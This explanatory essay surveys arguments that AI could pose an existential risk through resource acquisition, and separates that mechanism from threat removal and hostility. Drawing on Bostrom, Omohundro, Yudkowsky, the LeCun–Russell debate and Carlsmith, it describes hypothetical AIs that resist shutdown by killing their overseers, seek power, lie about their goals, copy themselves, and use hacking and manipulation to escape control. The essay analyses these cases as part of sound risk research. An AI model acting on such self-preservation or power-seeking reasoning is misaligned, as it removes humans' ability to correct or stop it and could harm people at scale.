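# Resource acquisition and hostility in arguments that AI is an existential risk

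## Hostility, threat removal and side effect: the distinctions the debate uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or leave humanity alive but with no further say in its future. Many researchers and some heads of AI companies take this possibility seriously, while many others think it is remote or badly argued. Those who take it seriously disagree about what would go wrong. Some worry mainly about people using AI as a weapon. Others worry that governments and firms will keep handing decisions to machines until they can no longer take any back, or that AI systems will pursue goals nobody wanted them to have.

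In the version of the worry about unwanted goals familiar from films, a machine becomes conscious, comes to hate its makers and goes to war with them. The resource argument, which researchers have developed since the 2000s, does not depend on hatred. An AI could pursue almost any goal better with more computers, energy and raw materials, so a very capable one would gather them, and humans would lose the resources they need to live.

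A closely related argument is that an AI might attack people to stop them from switching it off, again without hating anyone. Authors often make this argument and the resource argument together, so anyone who wants to know how good the resource argument is, or how many people make it, has to separate the two first.

### The outcome in question

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its permanence distinguishes it from other catastrophes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, call an event catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population.

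*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three forms that elimination could take: every human dies; civilisation collapses and the survivors can never restore a viable one; or humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, with no realistic way to regain it. This lasting loss of control is usually called disempowerment. It can end in extinction, but people could also live through it in good health and material comfort.

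An argument that AI will cause extinction therefore has to explain how a disaster would kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in different circumstances, and some of them might adapt. An AI that took half the world's farmland would cause an unprecedented famine, but that alone would not be enough to show that humanity would die out.

### Goals, and what helps with them

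Saying that an AI has "goals" need not imply that it has feelings. The word need only mean that the system persists in pursuing an outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in human extinction, illustrates this in its position paper *The Problem* with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish plays to win, and when an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another.

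A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes final goals as an agent's raison d'être, to which it tailors everything else it does. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal in humans. Hardly anyone feels a drive to do it, but people with very different lives do it because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of whatever they care about.

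Bostrom's paper also states the two theses on which the resource argument usually rests. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the thesis allows for a brilliant planner whose only concern is counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, not which goals engineers will find easy to build in or which goals real systems will have. On this view, even a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind or cruel.

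The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. Bostrom argues that achieving certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

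Resource acquisition means gaining control of compute (computing power), energy, materials, money or land as a means to something else. Sienicki and Sienicki add information, tools and human cooperation. They argue that if an agent gains new options with no drawbacks and keeps all its old ones, the best result it can expect cannot get worse, because it can always ignore the new options, but it may not improve either. In practice, acquiring resources usually has drawbacks, since it takes time and may provoke a response from whoever had them before. Power-seeking is broader and means trying to gain or keep the ability to shape outcomes. An AI that talked its operators out of replacing it would be seeking power even if it acquired no extra energy or compute.

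How many resources an agent would want depends on its kind of goal. An agent with an open-ended goal can always use more resources to further it, while one with a satiable goal eventually has enough. The distinction is less clear for at least one kind of agent, an idealised one that maximises its chance of success. Bostrom imagines such an agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

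Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI acts on and those its developers or users intended. Developers can ask for the wrong thing, or they can ask for the right thing and get a system that pursues something else. MIRI thinks the more basic problem is getting any chosen goal into a system, and that developers are nowhere near solving it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the score engineers use in training, the instruction a user types and the goal that best describes how the system behaves can all differ.

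### One machine, three reasons

Suppose an AI's developers tell it to compute the digits of pi, an example Bostrom also uses, and it adopts this as its final goal. The goal is open-ended because pi has no last digit. Suppose also that the AI is extremely capable and that, some years later, it has killed a great many people. There are at least three possible explanations for the killings.

A hostility scenario is one in which an AI harms humans out of hatred, revenge or a wish to dominate. In the hostile version of the pi story, the machine comes to resent the people who made it and set it to drudgery, and it takes revenge. Such a machine no longer has pi as its only final goal, since it would give up some digits to see its makers suffer. Bostrom sees no reason to expect human passions in artificial minds generally, though he allows that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human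 motives. People could also make an AI malevolent on purpose, and *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) ranks such an AI as the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. Hostility is therefore a possible route to disaster, but it needs a separate explanation because neither of Bostrom's theses accounts for it.

In the second story, the machine notices that its engineers can cut the power. It can't produce new digits while it is offline, so it disables the engineers and then anyone else who could stop it. This is threat removal, which means harm that an AI deliberately does to people who could stop it or compete with it, as a means to its goal. The machine has no grudge against the engineers and would have no reason to hurt them if they couldn't interfere.

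In the third story, the machine covers farmland with solar panels to get electricity, one region after another, and the people who ate what grew there starve. This is side-effect harm, in which an AI harms people by using what they need, without aiming to harm them. If those people found other food, it would not hinder the machine's plans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also includes solar panels on farmland. It sorts scenarios by whether anyone intends to kill and classes this one as unintentional. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) uses a similar comparison, in which road builders destroy an anthill though they have nothing against ants.

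An awkward case falls in between, because a machine might take human bodies apart for material. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this case in a list of claims that Caplan (2016), an economist, reproduced in order to answer it. He says that an AI that makes paperclips need not hate you, but it could use your atoms, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. "Side effect" is an odd term for this kind of killing, but the case belongs with the resource argument because the machine gains from the atoms and not from the death itself.

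### Deliberate harm without malice

An attack can be intentional without being hostile, though everyday speech links the two because people who set out to kill usually bear their victims some ill will. In the second story about the pi machine, the machine attacks the engineers on purpose, and would have to plan the attack with some care, yet it regards them roughly as it would a locked door. MIRI writes that for an AI trying to get a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise write that an AI's resistance to human intervention would not show that it hated humans. Grey and Segerie say that power-seeking is not about robots wanting to dominate people.

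Foreseeing a harm does not make it threat removal. The solar-panel machine may know that people will starve, but their starvation does nothing for its plan, and the machine gives it no weight. This is why so much of this literature uses the word "indifference". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* also applies the word to a well-meaning AI that doesn't know what people value and might conclude that keeping everyone on hallucinogenic drugs is best for the human race. That outcome could still be an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't support the resource argument, because nobody goes short of food or land and nobody is in the AI's way.

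### Why the two instrumental reasons travel together

The pi machine can have both instrumental reasons at once, and in the best-known version of the example it does. Bostrom concludes that such an agent would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself. In a footnote, he applies this to humans: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Only the claim about threats is hedged. Whether humans threaten a superintelligence depends on how far ahead of them it is, but they are made of usable matter in any case.

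Later authors have kept pairing the two motives, but sometimes without the reasoning behind them. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the pi case with both motives and explains both by saying that more resources help an agent achieve its goal. That explains why the agent would take the land and the electricity, but not why it would remove threats, which would make sense even for an agent that already had all the resources it could use. Grey and Segerie likewise write, in a passage about acquiring resources and keeping options open, that an advanced system might seek control over whatever could interfere with its objectives, including the humans who might turn it off.

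Nate Soares of MIRI gives two separate reasons in *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first is that an indifferent AI would consume the energy that humans and other living things depend on. The second is that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. This second reason affects the scale of the harm because it makes all of humanity a threat to the AI, rather than just the few engineers who could switch it off. Soares calls the outcome "overdetermined", meaning that either reason would be enough on its own.

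Resource acquisition and threat removal also reinforce each other. Bostrom notes that an agent could spend extra resources on backup systems and defences, so fear of interference is a reason to acquire more. In turn, people who resist losing their farmland to the agent become a threat to it. A conflict that began over land could turn into threat removal within a week, and an observer who arrived late might find it hard to tell which motive was at work.

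Harm from threat removal and harm as a side effect would need different remedies. Suppose engineers built a machine to compute digits of pi, and it did not resist shutdown. It would have no motive to attack the people who could shut it down, but it would keep covering fields with solar panels until they did, and someone would have to notice in time. Suppose instead that the machine had all the energy it could ever use from a source far from any human. It would have no need to cover the fields, but it might still attack the engineers to prevent them from shutting it down.

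### Two questions to ask of the evidence

The evidence in this debate consists of philosophical papers, theorems, laboratory experiments, incident reports, surveys and newspaper stories. Two questions apply to all of it, and their answers often differ.

Evidence supports the resource argument if it makes it more likely that an AI would take what humans need, on a scale that they could not survive or reverse. The argument has several steps, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. A system might have an incentive to acquire resources and not act on it, or act and fail, or succeed and do damage from which people recover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of that thesis establishes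 one. He identifies a real gap, since it is much harder to show that the systems people actually build would take electricity from eight billion people who object than to show that more electricity would help with computing pi.

The other question is how prominent the resource argument is, that is, whether people who warn about AI have this mechanism in mind or another, such as threat removal, hostility or deliberate misuse. Newspaper articles about paperclips, however many there were, would show only that the idea is famous. An experiment in which an AI agent grabbed extra computing power would help test whether the argument is true, but it wouldn't show what most researchers fear. A passage that names both instrumental reasons, as Bostrom's does, counts towards the prominence of each, but on its own it doesn't show which one the author thinks would lead an AI to kill people.

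## How the resource argument was first made

One of the oldest versions of the argument comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report it in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Minsky suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might end up taking over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Many mathematicians would welcome a program that could settle the conjecture, and nobody in Minsky's example intends any harm.

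Russell and Norvig tell the story in one sentence, without explaining how the program would take control of the planet or what would happen to the people living on it. The story has no off switch and no engineer trying to intervene, so it is a purer case of resource acquisition than most later examples. The program's goal can also be completed, since it would have no more use for the computers after finding a proof or a counterexample. But nobody knows how much computing a proof would take, and the program might use up the planet's resources first.

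### Paperclips and atoms

Bostrom uses the paperclip example twice in a short 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first uses it to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could be content to serve humanity and have no wish to free itself. It could also have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom does not yet say what the machine would use to make the paperclips.

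Bostrom makes the resource argument near the end of the paper. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and the superintelligence starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not say explicitly that people would die. He also describes two failures that need not involve resources. In one, the creators build a superintelligence that serves only themselves, and in the other, a superintelligence brings about a world that looks desirable but has lost something essential to human flourishing. In a separate passage on threats, he writes that a superintelligence could "kill off all other agents", persuade them to behave differently, or block their interference. This describes what it would be able to do, and Bostrom gives no reason why it would choose killing over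 the other two options.

The 2003 paper contains a vivid example but not yet a general argument, since Bostrom never claims in it that most goals would end this way. He even recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology in warfare. In March 2003, Yudkowsky also mentioned a paperclip maximiser in a post to the Extropians mailing list.

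Yudkowsky's own best-known sentence comes from a chapter published five years later, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). An AI neither hates you nor loves you, he writes, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence follows a scenario about speed, in which an AI thinks a million times faster than a person and has worked out how proteins fold. It orders custom-made molecules by courier and within about a week, which he reckons would give it 19,500 years of thinking time, has molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He admits that the details are only something he thought up. An AI with such tools could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would be fatal for us unless it took account of the effects on living things.

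Humans are hardly a threat to the AI in this scenario. Yudkowsky writes that the AI need not bother with robot armies or blackmail, and that by the time anyone has thought of doing something, it is too late. His sentence about atoms is therefore almost entirely about resources rather than removing a threat, but only because he assumes the AI gains so much power so quickly. He assumed this partly because he thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely, though he said he could not calculate this precisely. He also treated absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption, under which a design is wrong if it would hurt people given unlimited power, even if the AI never gets that power. This is a sensible way to test a design, but it is not evidence that an AI could rebuild the solar system.

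### A chess robot that needs money

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes an argument that its author, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, meant to apply to nearly all advanced AI systems. It starts with a chess-playing robot, which sounds harmless, and argues that the robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, and the fullest short statement of his reasoning is the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He counts as intelligent any system that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it, whether engineers build it from neural networks or from something else.

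A powerful enough system of this kind could change its own software. It would have a strong reason to improve itself, because learning faster would help it do better for the whole of its future. But a careless change might alter its goals, which would be a disaster by the standard of its present goals. It will therefore work out exactly what its goals are and protect them.

An agent also has reason to remove inconsistencies in what it wants. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive round in circles, using up time and energy without being better off. An agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome, weighting the scores by probability, and picking the action with the highest total.

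The two drives that matter most here, self-preservation and resource acquisition, follow from this. A chess robot can't play once it is switched off, so allowing that to happen scores very badly. More space, time, free energy and matter would help with almost any goal, and the system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems, illustrates the second drive with the chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use extra money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

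Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He was not predicting that every AI would steal regardless of what people did, and he ends the talk by hoping for systems that have human values as well as intelligence.

Threat removal is at least as prominent as resource acquisition in this work. Omohundro starts his list of the robot's bad habits with its resistance to being turned off, and he mentions resource acquisition in a single sentence near the end of the talk. He later went further in a paper quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), writing that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will have a motive to develop "the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist". The robot in this example is trying to avoid being unplugged and takes nothing from the roboticist.

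The talk also includes a case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, that complicates the distinction between instrumental harm and hostility. In a conflict, an agent might gain by rewriting its goals so that it values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would hurt it, and then letting its opponents see the change. The threat of revenge would deter them because it would be genuine. Such an agent could start with no ill will towards anyone and still end up wanting revenge for its own sake.

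*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro's opening example, a chess program, on the grounds that the program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is right about ordinary chess programs. Stockfish compares moves on a board and cannot consider its power supply or its owner's bank account. Omohundro's argument requires a machine that represents the wider world and chooses actions in it. His definition of an intelligent system includes this requirement, but the chess example makes it easy to overlook.

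### Bostrom's general version

Bostrom built on Omohundro's argument in his 2012 paper but did not accept every step. Omohundro expects advanced systems to correct their own irrationalities. Bostrom replies that an agent loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and it may save some effort. His version requires only that an agent be good at finding means to its ends, not that it be perfectly rational.

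The paper's section on resources begins by noting that people gather far more than they need, mostly for social reasons such as status, influence and finding a mate. Bostrom gives two reasons why a superintelligence might keep acquiring resources even with no rivals to impress. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal, including faster computers. Expansion would also take far fewer resources. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from whatever it finds, it can colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to run computers that planned for that planet, or to defend it.

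Bostrom makes his firmest claim about resource acquisition for a "singleton", an agent with no serious rival. Expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to gather and convert resources, or for agents that compete with others of similar power. He adds that nobody yet fully understands how uncertainty about rivals would change the calculation. No AI system today is a singleton, so his firmest claim doesn't apply to any existing system.

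His conclusion is also conditional. A machine that computes pi might cooperate with people while that was the best way to get more digits, but its behaviour would change at once if it expected to get more by destroying humanity. An AI's good conduct while it still needs people is therefore weak evidence of what it would do when it no longer needed them.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, named the resource scenario "infrastructure profusion". An agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, and as a side effect prevents humanity from realising its potential. One of his examples is Minsky's program, which in his telling converts the solar system into computing material, including the bodies of the people who wanted to know the answer. Bostrom distinguishes this scenario from "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the wording of its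 goal in a way its makers would hate.

Bostrom's book also describes, in more detail than the earlier texts, how an AI could acquire resources. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to its sixth chapter, lists the "superpowers" Bostrom thinks would matter. They include hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure; economic productivity, to earn money that could pay for a takeover; and social manipulation, to win support and escape control. An AI has a superpower only relative to other agents, so a skill that might otherwise be decisive could be ordinary in a world with many such systems. Bostrom combines these points to argue that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Gallow later tested this claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*.

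### The argument in five steps

None of these texts sets the whole argument out as a list, but a fair reconstruction would run like this:

1. A very capable AI could have almost any final goal.
2. If its goal is open-ended, more resources would help it do better.
3. A capable enough AI could get those resources, even if people objected.
4. Humans live on some of the resources, consist of some of them, and guard others.
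5. Nothing in the AI's goal gives it a reason to leave humans what they need.

It follows that the AI would take what humans live on, and that humanity would die out or lose its future. The word "guard" adds threat removal to the argument, because it gives the AI a reason to attack anyone who defends these resources. Even without that word, people would lose their farmland and the atoms in their bodies.

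Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the fullest argument that an AI could have almost any goal. In it, he responds to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that killing people is wrong. He argues that even if there are moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine might be superb at prediction and planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Caplan, though a sceptic, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

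The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so getting from "an AI could have a goal that ignores people" to "the AI we build will have one" requires an explanation of how developers fail. Bostrom's 2003 paper's explanation is that well-meaning programmers make a single big mistake. In 2012 he adds that it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That may be true, but nobody is trying to build a machine that values only digits of pi. Whether an AI with slightly wrong goals would still leave people enough to live on is a separate question.

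The texts also differ in how they support the claim that the AI could get what it wanted. Omohundro mostly assumes it when he speaks of "sufficiently powerful" systems. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue for it, and both rely on one AI becoming far more capable than everyone else. If many systems of similar strength developed together, the first two steps would not change, but an AI that wanted the world's farmland would have to take it from owners with capable machines of their own.

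### Why these authors left hatred out

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom called the habit of treating superintelligence as humanlike a rich source of misconceptions. In 2012 he illustrated the mistake with an example from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would share the human artist's tastes. Bostrom thinks an AI could be stranger than the alien. Because the alien evolved, one might expect it to care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

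The resource argument needs no consciousness in the machine and no villain among the programmers.

The resource argument also makes prediction possible when nobody knows what the AI wants. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they chose. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. If neither of these helps much, one can ask what would be useful for a wide range of goals. This last method works whether the machine cares about paperclips or prime numbers. It gives no similar reason to expect hatred, because a wish to hurt people would get in the way of most goals.

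The argument is vague because it is general. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pursue things like resources and security, but says we can't foresee its particular actions, since it might think of means that don't occur to us. The argument therefore gives no date or sequence of events that anyone could check in advance.

### Does the argument assume an urge to dominate?

Some prominent scientists have thought that the argument still relies on assumptions about human psychology. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fears of what he calls the "Robopocalypse" confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. The two go together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, produced us. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief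 AI scientist at Facebook, said much the same in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate, and that intelligence no more produces such a drive than horns do.

This is a good argument against stories about resentful robots, but Bostrom agrees with its premise. The claim that intelligence doesn't supply the goal is nearly the same as the orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is over whether a machine without any urge to dominate might still have reasons to take resources and to stop people from interfering.

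The point came up when LeCun shared the article on Facebook and other researchers replied. The post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and textbook author, answered with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He had already used this robot in a Scientific American article to argue that a machine can try to survive even if nobody programmed it to, since it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. In the thread he modeled the case as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and collects rewards. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best policy is always to press the button, and that this involves neither hatred nor love of power.

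To illustrate his reasoning, suppose the human has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching the robot off before the coffee arrives. If the robot leaves the human alone, it succeeds 99.9% of the time, and if it presses the button, it always succeeds. So it presses the button, and it would do so however small the chance of being switched off. Zador objected that killing people is risky, because others will retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brings a 1 in 100 chance of failure, the robot's chance of success drops to 99%, and it does better by leaving the human alone.

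Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in the model as he defined it. That was true, but it leaves open how closely the model resembles the real world. His example answers the charge of projecting human urges onto machines, because it proves that a machine can have a reason to kill without having any emotion. But it doesn't show that this reason would usually outweigh the machine's reasons not to kill.

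Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around the off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can ever switch off is also something we are trying to avoid. Both were right, but about different outcomes, since the force field could take away humanity's control over the future without killing anyone.

LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. He argued that engineers could add new terms to the objective as problems appeared, much as laws and education shape human behaviour. If that failed, they could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first, and he expected this specialised machine to win every time if it had similar computing resources.

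Russell said that people put the wrong objective into powerful systems all the time. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had deployed the wrong objective across a platform with billions of users. LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction of a mistake. The example supports both of them, because it shows that capable engineers choose bad objectives but can also change them, at least when the system doesn't resist. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, worried that future systems might foil attempts to set their objectives, and LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set them.

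LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without reference to the objective. That was a fair description in 2019, but it is less reassuring now that companies have built agents that plan and act over many steps.

The exchange, famous as a debate about instrumental convergence, has little to do with resources. The coffee robot kills to remove a threat and doesn't take anything people need. The closest the thread comes to side-effect harm is Russell's comparison with fossil-fuel companies. LeCun had claimed that existential threats to humanity have to be designed as such. Russell pointed to climate change, which many people regard as a threat on nearly that scale. Oil companies weren't set up to damage the climate, but they did so by pursuing profit, an objective that left the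 climate out.

Bengio suggested that the real difference might be risk tolerance. LeCun and Zador would perhaps be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, and Russell would not, given the stakes. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, thought both sides should instead have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given the real world and the goals an AI might plausibly have. That seems right, and it also applies to Bostrom's and Omohundro's texts, which argue that resources would be useful for most goals but don't estimate how often taking them would be worth the trouble.

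### Would a modest goal be safe?

LeCun's first point in the thread was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its instinct for self-preservation disappears and you can turn it off. The more general objection to the resource argument is that most things people ask for are limited, and a machine with a limited goal should need limited resources.

Bostrom had answered in 2012 with the example of an agent that makes 32 paperclips and keeps rechecking its work. Suppose that after several checks the agent puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million. Another check, which would catch and correct nine out of ten remaining mistakes, raises its chance of success by nine in ten million. If the agent maximises expected utility and nothing else matters to it, it will do the check even for this tiny gain, then look for resources to do another. The coffee robot would be in the same position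 if it could never be quite certain that it had delivered the coffee.

Bostrom's condition, that rechecking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about, is hard to meet. If the agent's goal included even a small penalty for using resources, equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 loss in its chance of success, the extra check would no longer be worth it. Seizing a power station to run the check would not be worth it either if the owners might destroy the paperclips in the fight. The reply works best for the singleton Bostrom has in mind, which is already so powerful that it can expand without risk, but the objection mostly stands for weaker agents.

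The example shows that putting a number in the goal is not enough to make an agent stop. One could instead build an agent that settles for any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that a plan to convert the planet into checking equipment would also pass the 95% test. The agent would have no special reason to choose that plan, but its goal would not rule it out.

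## What risk documents since 2021 say would harm humanity

Bostrom's argument is most convincing for a machine with no rivals, and Yudkowsky's relies on a machine that has nanotechnology within about a week. Carlsmith tries to avoid both assumptions in the best-known later version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He puts less weight than earlier authors on sudden leaps in ability or on one actor coming to dominate the world, and he avoids treating AIs as maximisers of expected utility. He sets out his argument as a chain of premises, so critics can say which premise they think is weak. Thorstad disputes the premise that depends on instrumental convergence, but treats Carlsmith's argument as a leading formulation.

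### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what will happen by 2070. In slightly simplified wording, its premises are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
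4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the six to get the probability of the whole argument. He put roughly 65% on the first premise and roughly 5% on all six, which implies about an 8% chance that the other five hold if the first does (0.05 divided by 0.65). Most of his doubt was about what people and machines would do once such systems were possible. In May 2022 he added that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He calls these figures subjective and highly unstable.

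The first premise has three parts, which are capability, planning and strategic awareness. A capable system, as Carlsmith defines it, beats the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. To judge strategic awareness, he suggests asking whether the system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The first question is about resources and the second is about a threat. In 2021 he thought that AlphaGo, a program that plans only on a Go board, lacked strategic awareness, and he doubted that self-driving cars had it. Chatbots can now discuss both questions fluently, but Carlsmith also requires a system to use such predictions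 in its own planning.

Companies might avoid the problem by building systems that don't plan. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive's long-term planning with several narrow programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. The combined system is directed at raising the company's earnings, even though no single program is. Humans could do some of these jobs as a check on the rest, though Carlsmith thinks efficiency may push them out as the machines get faster.

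Carlsmith later restated the case in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, an essay for an Oxford University Press collection. Thorstad dates the restatement to 2025 and reproduces its premises, which give the same six steps in fewer words. Neither version mentions resources in its premises. The fourth and fifth are about power, and the sixth calls humanity's loss of power a catastrophe, whether or not it leads to starvation.

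### How resources fit into power

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever would help many agents with different objectives achieve them in a particular setting. He acknowledges that power is useful almost by definition, but that doesn't mean an AI would seek it. He calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, which could turn out to be false of the systems people actually build.

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks an AI can misbehave in ways that might do a lot of harm without threatening humanity's whole future. In one of his examples, an AI runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, leaving town B without any. He thinks the AI would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away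 from it. He compares failures without power-seeking to a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it.

This reasoning counts against the argument that an AI would threaten humanity just by taking resources. The machine that covers farmland with solar panels to compute digits of pi, but doesn't resist shutdown, gains power in Carlsmith's sense because land and electricity are useful for many things. But it makes no effort to keep that power when people want the land back. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct a system that neither seeks power nor defends what it has. The solar-panel machine fits only the second half of that description, since it does seek power. Still, if he is right, taking resources threatens humanity mainly when the AI also defends what it has taken, which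 involves removing threats.

Carlsmith lists five instrumental goals, taken from Bostrom and Omohundro, and resource acquisition comes last. He also gives about seventeen examples of what unintended power-seeking might look like. An AI might make backup copies of itself, lie about its goals, impersonate people, manipulate politics or resist retraining. Only two of the examples are plainly about resources. In one an AI gets money or computing power, and in the other it takes control of physical infrastructure such as factories. None of the examples describes an AI using up something that people need to live.

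Carlsmith describes one experiment in terms of resources. OpenAI trained two teams of simple AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders scored points for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team scored anything for touching the objects, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders locked away ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could use them to get over the hiders' walls. "Resource" fits the ramps less well than the blocks, since the hiders controlled the ramps only to keep them from the seekers, but "power" covers both kinds of control.

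Carlsmith considers the objection that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power, even though they plan and understand their situation. He replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on all that work is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI might likewise take power if doing so were as easy as crossing the street. Human restraint is therefore weak evidence about very capable machines, but the danger also depends on how easy taking power turns out to be.

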